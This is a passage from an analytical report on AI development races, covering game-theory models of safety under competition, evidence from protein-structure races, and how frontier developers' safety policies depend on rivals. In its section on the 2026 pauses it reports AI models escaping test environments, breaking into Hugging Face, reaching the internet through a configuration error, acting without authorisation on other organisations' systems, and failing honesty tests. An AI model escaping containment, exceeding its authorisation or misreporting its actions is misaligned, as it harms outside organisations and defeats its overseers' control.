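This can't happen in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because the follower never wins. Followers are always at least as reckless as the leader, but their recklessness matters only because it forces the leader to hurry.

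*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines dangerous followers by modelling two states that learn more about a technology over time. At each stage, a state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. A state that is behind can compete with the leader only by deploying a system at the limit of its understanding. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a system it understands better, or wait without falling further behind.

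A simple example shows how this can make a follower gamble. Suppose the first row gives a project's chances if it deploys now, whether it is behind or level. The other rows show what happens if it waits.

| Choice | Wins safely | Disaster | Rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Wait, when behind | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Wait, when level | 50% | 0% | 50% |

With the same payoffs as before, deploying now is worth 0.9 − 0.5e. Waiting is worth 1 − 0.9e to a project that is behind, so that project should deploy now if its enmity, e, is above 0.25. Waiting is worth 1 − 0.5e to a project that is level, which is better than deploying now whatever its enmity. In this example, helping the follower catch up would remove the danger.

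A project that is very far behind may not gamble. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits, while deploying now gives it a 2% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster. It should gamble only if its enmity is above 0.83. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches the same conclusion more generally. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the follower is fairly close, the follower cuts corners on safety, and the shared risk falls when it catches up.

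*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. In its experiment, human players' unsafe choices varied more with the state of the race than with the level of risk.

The most dangerous follower is therefore one that still has a chance. In September, the six developers 10 to 12 ECI points behind GPT-6 Astra may have fit that description better than Anthropic, which was only two points behind. A policy focused only on the two leaders could miss the project with the strongest reason to gamble.

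*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns that safety research can backfire. Suppose a project chooses a modest system with a 5% risk of disaster over a powerful one with a 30% risk. If researchers cut the powerful system's risk to 15%, the project may switch to it, raising its risk of disaster from 5% to 15%. This effect, called *risk compensation*, is no longer a problem once the powerful system is safer than the modest one, or if the project was going to use the powerful system anyway.

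### When the loser can cause a disaster too

A project that loses the race may still test or release a dangerous system. To allow for this, Emery-Xu and colleagues model overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's safety and the loser's. The loser's weight can range from zero to a half.

The more the loser's safety counts, the more dangerous the race becomes. Precautions slow a project just as much as before, but it now gets only part of the benefit, so it takes fewer. When nobody knows any project's capability, and there are two projects, an enmity of 1, a μ of 2 and no luck, both projects take full precautions if only the winner's safety counts. If the loser's safety counts equally, each project halves its safety, and the risk rises from zero to 50%.

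Averaging the projects' safety probably understates the risk of disaster. Two projects that are each 90% safe have an average safety of 90%, but if both launch their systems and their failures are independent, the chance that neither causes a disaster is 81%.

In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues advise policymakers worried about systems built by the losers of the race to pay more attention to highly capable projects. They suggest giving those projects incentives not to shirk, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

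### If safety work helps a project win

One objection to all these models is that safety work often makes an AI better. An AI that follows instructions reliably is safer and also easier to sell. Customers may avoid a developer with a bad safety record, and governments may shut it down.

If precautions reduce performance by only half as much as Armstrong and colleagues assumed, the score becomes c − s/2. With the same lead, the leader can then choose twice as much safety, 2Δ/e. If precautions don't reduce performance on balance, every project takes them all and there is no race to the bottom.

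*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a model in which two projects divide a market each round in proportion to their speed. With some probability, the public finds out that a project has ignored safety and refuses its products. Suppose a reckless project works 50% faster than a careful one. It would get 60% of the market instead of the 50% it would get by being careful. If precautions cost nothing apart from the lost speed, the project gains from recklessness in that round only if the chance of being caught is below one in six. This calculation leaves out the prize for finishing the whole race first, which makes recklessness more tempting.

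A developer that cares only about profit will do the safety work that pays for itself, whether or not it has rivals. The race models are about the remaining safety work, such as delaying a release for two months to check whether an AI deceives its testers. The objection therefore reduces the problem without removing it, and the size of the reduction depends on how much of the necessary safety work customers can see. Customers quickly notice unreliable answers, but they may not notice a small risk of catastrophe until the catastrophe happens.

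### If second place is worth having

Critics also object that AI isn't a winner-take-all race. Several companies sell similar models at once, and the second to build AGI might still become very rich. The enmity parameter, e, already allows for this. If second place is worth 80% as much as first, e is 0.2, and a leader that is 0.1 ahead can keep half of its precautions, compared with a tenth when e is 1.

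If luck plays no part in who wins, lower stakes don't make a dead heat any safer, since Δ/e is zero for any enmity above zero. They help a lot once luck plays some part. When m is 10, two equal projects keep only 20% of full safety if e is 1, but they take every precaution if e is 0.2. Uncertainty about who will win and a decent reward for losing can together make a close race safe when neither could do so alone.

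*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar set-up for two countries that can either race to superintelligence or accept a moratorium. Both the size of the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about who will win can vary. The title refers to the possibility that self-interest alone leads countries to a moratorium.

However, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that rivals may ignore even an enormous danger. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a disaster that would ruin everyone, whoever wins. A project deciding whether to race faces that risk whether it wins or loses, so however large the disaster would be, the only difference between winning and losing is the prize.

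The argument is correct if the risk is the same whoever wins and whatever the project does. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk is lower if a careful project wins than if a reckless one does. The argument also fails if a project's restraint would lead a rival to slow down. People who expect their rivals to race at full speed regardless will find it persuasive, and if every project believes it, every project will race.

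Projects may also disagree about how bad a disaster would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a state that is concerned about disasters takes more risks when its rival is unconcerned than when its rival is equally concerned.

### If projects can respond to one another or make agreements

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each project chooses its level of safety once and can't react to what the others do. They suggest that projects could escape the equilibrium by sharing technology, merging or making agreements. Real developers can also watch their rivals and slow down or speed up in response, which may be enough to escape it even without a binding agreement.

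Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or slow down AI development at any time. Each firm cares only about its own profits. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, the firms keep pace with safety knowledge without any agreement. If it is intermediate, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

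The risk may have to be very high before profit alone makes pacing attractive. Suppose two evenly matched firms' profits would grow 40% a year if they raced, or 20% a year if they kept pace with safety knowledge. Both would prefer pacing only if racing would bring disaster at an average rate of more than about 20% a year. A society that cared about more than the firms' profits would want to slow down at a much lower risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the firms counted some of society's losses as their own.

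They also found that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, which is that a project that knows its rival's capability may decide that cutting corners is worthwhile. Here, projects use information about what a rival does next to reward restraint and punish cheating, which is possible only if the race lasts long enough for them to respond.

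*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can't restart once they have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, they stop before the technology passes a certain level. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes.

The effect of faster monitoring also depends on trust. If a firm strongly suspects that its rival will never stop, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, faster monitoring can at first make things worse, because a firm that would have stopped on its own now prefers to wait to see if its rival stops first. Once monitoring is fast enough, early stopping becomes possible again. Partial transparency could therefore be worse than none, which is a problem for governments that have to build monitoring in stages.

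A formal agreement could change the payoffs instead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses Armstrong and colleagues' model to study a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. Suppose capabilities are public, the leader is 0.1 ahead and enmity is 0.5. If the winner must give away a quarter of its payoff and the loser's payoff stays the same, the follower has less reason to overtake, so the leader can raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.3. If enmity is 1, the promise doesn't improve safety, because the follower gets nothing by losing and would still prefer three-quarters of the prize.

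Promising losers a share of the benefits would work better when enmity is high, since it lowers enmity directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest agreements in which leaders share technology with weak followers, or pay them, so that the followers don't race. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up the bomb. Offering AI on the same terms would be harder, because a developer can use an advanced model to help build the next one.

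### Which conclusions survive

The conclusion that enmity adds risk holds up best. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, and in the versions with luck and with dangerous followers, more enmity never makes the race safer and usually makes it more dangerous. The conclusion that more competitors add risk holds up nearly as well, though it can fail when projects know only their own capability.

The claim that close rivals will neglect safety holds if dropping safety work would save a lot of time compared with the time a project could gain or lose by luck, if second place is worth much less than first, and if the rivals can't see and respond to one another's moves. Developers with similar scores may meet all three conditions, but their scores alone don't prove that they do. A project that is some way behind can also be more dangerous than one that is level with its rivals.

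The claim that information makes a race more dangerous is the weakest of the original results. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that AI developers have published a great deal about their capabilities and still invested in safety. The researchers also advise against relying too much on any one model, including their own. While it remains so uncertain when AGI will arrive, publishing capability assessments probably does more good than harm.

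How an assessor presents its results could matter as much as whether it publishes them. In these models, a project decides how much safety to give up based on how decisive it thinks the race is. A ranking that gives one project a two-month lead with no margin of error makes it look as if a few weeks could settle the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress can increase risk in this way. Calling the same two projects level, give or take several months, is more accurate and gives neither a good reason to skip a safety test to save a few weeks.

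## Whether close competitors do cut safety work

The race models assume that a project will take fewer precautions if that helps it win. This is hard to check for AI developers, because they seldom disclose how much safety work they do, and nobody can see what they would have done without rivals. The best measurements come from biology, where scientists race to publish and a public database scores the quality of their work.

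### Races to solve protein structures

Biologists often find the three-dimensional shape of a protein by growing a crystal of it, firing X-rays at the crystal and fitting a model to the resulting pattern. The first team to publish gets more of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether the fear of coming second makes the work worse.

Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, founded in 1971 as an archive of protein structures. It records the dates on which each team collected its X-ray data and submitted its result. It also scores every structure on measures such as how detailed the data are and how well the model fits data the team had set aside. They combined three of these scores into a quality index for 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind.

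Competition was harder to measure. Hill and Stein counted a race when the losing team had already submitted its structure before the winner's became public. This happened with about 7% of structures. The count misses rivals that a team feared but that never appeared, so they also estimated how attractive each protein was by predicting its citations from facts scientists knew beforehand, such as its species and the number of earlier papers about it. Races were about 60% more likely for proteins at the 90th percentile of attractiveness than for those at the 10th.

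Teams finished attractive structures about two and a half months sooner than unattractive ones, which typically took 1.8 years. The attractive structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move an average structure down to roughly the bottom quarter.

Differences in difficulty seem to explain only a small part of the quality gap between attractive proteins and others. Adjusting for the size of the protein, which is a good guide to difficulty, shrank the gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded *structural genomics* groups, which aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups have less reason to fear losing a race, because they publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, compared with more than four-fifths for other teams. If attractive proteins were just harder, the quality of both kinds of team's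 work should fall equally on them. It fell much less for the structural genomics groups, which also spent slightly longer on attractive proteins.

| Comparison | Time spent | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive and unattractive proteins, ordinary teams | 2.5 months less | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, minus the difference among structural genomics groups | 4 months less | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
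| Survey: rival likely and rival unlikely | 6 months less | 3.4% fewer planned checks |

The 0.4 is a cautious estimate because it assumes that structural genomics groups feel no competition. But the comparison is imperfect, because these groups differ from ordinary teams in more than how much competition they feel. They finished more than a year sooner on average, partly because they rarely wrote a paper.

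In the survey, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They told a random half that another team was probably working on the same thing, and the rest that this was unlikely. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the rest. They planned to drop only a few of their checks, with larger cuts of 5% to 10% for the most substantial ones, such as repeating the main experiment. Scientists in other fields gave similar answers. Only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, and some who did may not have wanted to admit they would skip a check.

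Later teams eventually closed about three-quarters of the quality gap, but they usually had to grow a new crystal and start again. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

### How much of this applies to AI

Hill and Stein expect similar results in fields where researchers agree on which projects are valuable, where the penalty for losing is large, and where quality comes from steady work. AI developers largely agree on what is valuable and expect a large penalty for losing. Steady work also improves safety, since longer testing finds more faults, though it may still miss a critical fault.

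Scientists rushed even though finishing second still had value. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish. AI developers have much more money at stake, so they should be more tempted to rush.

Hill and Stein compared projects that were more likely to have a rival with projects that were less likely to have one. They didn't compare close races with lopsided ones, and the teams couldn't see one another's progress. Their results are good evidence that competition makes people less careful, but little evidence about whether a two-month lead is more dangerous than a two-year lead.

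A difference of 0.4 standard deviations in crystal quality also can't sensibly be converted into a chance of disaster, because poor quality isn't the same as danger. Other scientists can look up a structure's score and solve the structure again, whereas an AI's worst fault may be invisible until it does permanent harm. A developer is therefore less likely than a biologist to be found out, but has more to lose if something goes wrong.

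### Experiments with race games

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is closer to AI in subject, though not in stakes. It analyses the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Every Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

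The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitude to risk, measured in a separate test, didn't predict how they played.

The researchers then searched the data for other patterns. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. The effect in the title is weaker. Among pairs who had both just played Safe, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant only if the analysis included the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the effect of being ahead disappeared. A new experiment designed to test these patterns would give stronger evidence.

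Every pair played under the same competitive rules, so the experiment can't show whether competition itself makes people careless. A 2019 experiment by Leonid Tiokhin and Maxime Derex did vary competition. Players gathered evidence before guessing, and those racing a rival gathered less and were right less often. Other contest experiments have found that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner gets more of the prize.

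All these players risked small sums of their own. An executive who releases an unsafe AI also puts other people at risk, and must answer to lawyers, employees and regulators.

### Shortened tests and late reports

The most direct accusation that an AI developer cut safety work concerns OpenAI's o3. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with the model before its release, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the testing and linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, one of the outside testers, also said it had tested o3 for a relatively short time.

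The timing fits the race models, since GPT-4 had no close rival when OpenAI tested it and o3 had several. But OpenAI was also releasing models much more often by 2025, and each was a smaller step from the last, so it might have shortened its tests anyway. The people who spoke to the newspaper believed competition was the cause, which is better evidence than timing alone, but no published document confirms it.

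Other developers have published safety reports late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google said the first version was experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at the Seoul AI summit, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report in August, after safety researchers at rival companies complained. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Competition was intense in both cases, but nobody has shown that it caused the delays. A company can also finish its tests on time and publish the results late.

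GPT-5.2 is a clearer example of a rival affecting a release date. Google's Gemini 3 did so well in November 2025 that Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. *The Verge* reported that OpenAI then brought forward the launch of GPT-5.2, which came out on 11 December. Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, told reporters that the company had been working on the model for months and that the code red was not the reason for the date. OpenAI published a safety report the day it released the model, and there is no public evidence that it dropped any tests.

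In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the same day. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing its model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own rules required. OpenAI said the rules applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods, and that it had complied with the law. The two disagree about how to read a badly worded rule, and the shared release date does not show whether competition influenced OpenAI's reading.

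Companies also have commercial reasons for choosing a release date. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out only days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. OpenAI may have wanted to take some attention away from its rival, but that doesn't mean it cut a test short.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the second half of 2026, even though they were within weeks of each other, so close competition does not always override safety.

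In July, two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using online tools on its research computers. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release while it strengthened the test environments. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the company kept its largest planned training run on hold after the two weeks ended.

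OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first only to selected customers. Greg Brockman said at the launch that safety "has to become our top priority", according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Later that month, another model used a configuration error to get online during training and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, ANI reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

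During that second pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty.

Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorised actions on other organisations' systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

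In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Meta was then about 12 ECI points behind the best model, and some models of AI races predict that trailing projects like this will gamble on safety. But Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while implying that the industry didn't need a coordinated slowdown, and outsiders can't check how much of the delay was for safety.

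In an earlier case, in July 2025, Altman indefinitely postponed an open-weight model that OpenAI had planned to release the following week. He said the company needed more safety tests because it couldn't recall the model's weights after publishing them. Earlier that day, Moonshot had released Kimi K2, an open-weight model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek summary of TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI may also have delayed its model to improve it, since the head of the project said it should be one they were proud of in every respect. OpenAI released it about three weeks late.

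### Why the companies slowed down

Breakouts explain the timing of OpenAI's two training pauses better than anything else, since each pause followed one. Being ahead or behind doesn't seem to have decided the matter. OpenAI's best released model was slightly behind Anthropic's at the first pause, and GPT-6 Astra had overtaken Anthropic's model by the second. OpenAI also attributed the first pause to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's own safety rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

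The incidents also gave OpenAI selfish reasons to be careful. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them could complain, sue or stop buying its products. Researchers and government officials were calling for stronger oversight. No public evidence shows that a regulator or court ordered any of the pauses, but a company that expects an investigation may act before one begins.

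OpenAI probably withheld GPT-6.1 Astra mainly because of its customers. It said that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Business customers would soon notice either fault. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company's bar is extremely high "when we ship it to users", in a statement quoted in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI withheld only Astra, its most powerful new model, and still released a smaller one, GPT-6.1 Sol.

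These pauses are therefore good evidence that a close race doesn't stop companies from fixing faults that have embarrassed them or would annoy customers. They are much weaker evidence that companies will take precautions against a danger nobody has seen yet. Based on the race models, those are the precautions companies seem likely to cut.

The Hugging Face breach may have resulted from earlier neglect. Afterward, OpenAI closed some of the connections through which its models might reach the internet, but kept others for tasks such as logging. It also had AI agents look for weaknesses, and they found ways to get limited internet access through almost all the remaining services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. A company under less pressure might have looked for these weaknesses sooner, but plenty of companies without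 close rivals also neglect security until they have a breach.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that its stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Outsiders can only roughly estimate how far this set it back against competitors. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 ECI points a year, an 11-day stop would set a company back about 0.4 points, or a fifth of OpenAI's two-point lead over Anthropic in September. The first pause, of two weeks, would have set OpenAI back about half a point, but it came before the release that put OpenAI back in the lead. The true loss could be larger because the largest training run was on hold for longer. It could also be smaller, because staff could do other useful work in the meantime and Anthropic's own summer pause would have reduced whatever it gained from OpenAI's.

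Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed OpenAI's next flagship by two and a half to seven weeks, depending on when in October the company had planned to release it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and reported that it scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI seems to have lost some weeks of sales and publicity but little capability.

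Google took first place on two well-known rankings in October, but it had presumably trained most of Gemini 4 before OpenAI paused, so it would be a mistake to blame the pause.

After September, OpenAI found a way to be more careful without stopping. It now trains its frontier models without access to the live internet and gives them a stored copy of web pages to practise on. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports the company's view that training and most evaluation don't need a live connection. If so, this precaution slows development little, and OpenAI could have taken it before July. It also shows how a developer can become safer without falling behind in a race, by finding a precaution that slows it down less.

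The wish to slow down together has had less effect. In September, Anthropic's executives called for slower development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. By the end of November, both companies had released new flagship models, and Bloomberg described them as in a heated battle for business customers.

### How large the effect could be

The studies of scientists and the experiments with games both suggest that people take less care when they compete, and the accusations about o3 fit that pattern. Nobody has measured the size of the effect for AI. As a rough illustration, suppose a developer with no rivals would test a model for ten weeks, and competition shortened this by the same proportion as it shortened the biologists' work. Hill and Stein's estimates from the database put that at 11% to 20%, so the tests would lose one to two weeks. In their survey, scientists planned to finish a third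 sooner, which would shorten the tests by more than three weeks.

OpenAI's delays in 2026 were about the same length, so a serious incident can apparently slow a developer down as much as competition speeds it up. But the two effects don't cancel out, because competition can shorten the testing of every model, while the delays come only after something has gone wrong. They may come too late if the first serious failure is also the worst.

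Better evidence would be easy to collect. Developers could publish when their testers received each model, which tests they ran, and which others they would have run with another month. Researchers could then check whether testing gets shorter when a rival is close. The lead on the ECI has changed so often that they would already have a fair number of releases to compare.

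## Rules and plans that depend on who is ahead

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written down how they would treat a rival that is close to them or ahead. Each company's promises depend on its own judgement of how capable or careful another company is.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter makes the most generous of these promises. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

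In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader no longer has to cut its precautions to stay ahead if a follower has credibly promised to help.

However, the charter doesn't specify an outside judge or what evidence would settle the question. If Anthropic were slightly ahead, OpenAI could decide that AGI was more than two years away, that Anthropic wasn't careful enough, or that its own next model would reach AGI first. The typical trigger also works badly when projects are level. If two projects had made the same promise and each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, each could be obliged to drop its own work and help the other.

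The promise may no longer be in force. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that left it out, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. But the original charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June.

### Permission to respond to a careless rival

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests models for dangerous abilities and decides what safeguards they need. In April 2025 the company added that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed. It would also announce the adjustment, check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

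A reasonable argument for this is that refusing to give dangerous help prevents less harm if anyone can already get the same help from a rival's model. But the clause lets one company's carelessness excuse another's, and Fortune (2025) reported that it drew criticism when it appeared.

OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met. It can test a rival's released model, but it can't see all of the rival's safeguards, such as how the rival monitors accounts or protects the model from theft. Suppose two developers honestly follow the same rule, each keeping its safeguards 5% stronger than it believes the other's to be, but each underestimates the other's by 10%. The first developer lowers its safeguards to 94.5% of their original level, and the second responds by lowering its own to 89%. After two more adjustments they are at about 84% and 80%, although each developer thinks it is more careful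 than the other. The check on overall risk might stop this, but each step is small enough to look harmless.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The clause may therefore change.

### Anthropic's promise to pause if it is far enough ahead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to adequate safeguards whatever its competitors did, even if that meant pausing. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, made the commitment to delay depend on competitors. The company has revised the policy several times since, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains the following commitments.

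| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
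| A competitor has a better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and AI doing the research is a plausible cause. The July revision made clear that a steady or slowing pace doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

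The table has no row for a careless competitor that is equally capable. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it doesn't promise to. The commitment to delay is therefore weakest in the situation that is dangerous according to the race models.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision about risk. If the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers create anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of investors, must also approve. In that case, Anthropic must also publish an analysis comparing its models and precautions with its competitors'.

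The phrase "clear evidence" means that uncertainty counts against pausing. In September, the odds were about three to one that OpenAI had a better model than Anthropic. That would hardly be clear evidence of a lead for either company, even before allowing for unreleased models. Even a 12-month lead over a secretive rival might not qualify, since under the earlier formula such a leader had only a 69% chance of finishing first.

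GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives one reason for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could force the company to take burdensome precautions or pause. The new policy reduces that incentive but adds a similar one not to notice a lead.

OpenAI's promise to help a rival and Anthropic's promise to pause would give the two companies incentives to misjudge their rivals in opposite directions. OpenAI could avoid helping a rival by deciding that the rival is far from AGI, while Anthropic could avoid pausing by deciding that a rival is close. They could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same test results, and both continue their own work.

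Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item written by AI, repeats a *Financial Times* report from November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If that part was the threshold for automated research, the promise to pause would now depend only on whether Anthropic has a lead.

### How a project can spend a lead

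The leading project can use its lead to work on safety. If its rival keeps the same pace, a project that is 12 months ahead can delay by up to 12 months and still be first, while one that is six weeks ahead can delay by only six weeks.

Arrival dates are uncertain, so the leader may not finish first. The next table uses the earlier formula to show the leader's chance of being first when each project's arrival date is uncertain by six months.

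| Delay | Leader 12 months ahead | Leader six weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 57% |
| Six weeks | 89% | 50% |
| Six months | 76% | 29% |
| 12 months | 50% | 11% |

A project that delays by its whole lead has an even chance of finishing first. To keep its chance above 80%, the project with a 12-month lead can delay by only about five months.

It probably makes sense for a leading project to use its lead to slow down late rather than early. A month's delay loses roughly the same amount of ground whenever it happens, but researchers can learn more from a model that has dangerous abilities than from one that is too weak to have any. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes this argument about the 2023 calls for a pause, writing that slowing down then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. However, a project that waits may lose its lead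 before it needs it, since recent leads have typically lasted about seven weeks.

A company with a lead also won't necessarily use it for safety. OpenAI's charter describes being at the cutting edge as necessary for influencing how AI affects society, and Anthropic has commented that "you can't do safety from second place", according to a list of complaints in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a company in second place can still set a good example, though with less force. If two companies each believe that safety depends on their own lead, both will hurry to get or stay ahead.

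### The case for a wider lead

One proposed way to gain time for safety is to lengthen the leader's lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States needs a healthy lead over China so that it can slow down at the critical moment. He expected the government to take charge of AGI development. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

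Export controls are a less drastic way to widen a lead. They limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Chhabra (2025), who testified to the Senate for Anthropic, called this access the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI so they can shape the rules for it. The company believes this, but it also benefits commercially from controls that slow its Chinese competitors.

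The size of the American lead is fairly well established, at least for released models. In May, the US Commerce Department estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Amodei gives a typical range of six to 12 months.

A single American company can't safely slow down by the full length of America's lead over China if another American company is close behind it. Suppose the best American developer is eight months ahead of China but only six weeks ahead of an American rival. If it pauses for six months, the rival will overtake it. If both paused for six months, the US would still be ahead of China. To use the national lead for safety, American developers would have to slow down together or merge into a single project, and export controls alone don't achieve either.

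A merger would remove the domestic race, and Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging as a way out of the race they modelled. But it would also place AGI under one management. If that management were reckless or wanted power for itself, no competitor could offer an alternative, and a government that controlled the project might use it against its own critics. Supporters can reply that courts, legislators and inspectors could watch a public project, while private companies answer mainly to their owners. But those institutions would have to understand a secret project well enough to restrain it. According to Euronews, Sam Altman compares AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things. He told readers of his blog that the only solution is to share it widely, but that would also give up the lead.

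### Whether rivals would allow it

China might not accept being left behind. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state close to overwhelming AI superiority would threaten every other state's survival, so the others would try to stop it. They could steal its models, secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its data centers' power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this stand-off *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think a government AGI project would invite sabotage, because it would be hard to hide and rivals would see it as a bid for dominance. They oppose a bid for monopoly but not every kind of lead, since they support protecting chips and staying competitive.

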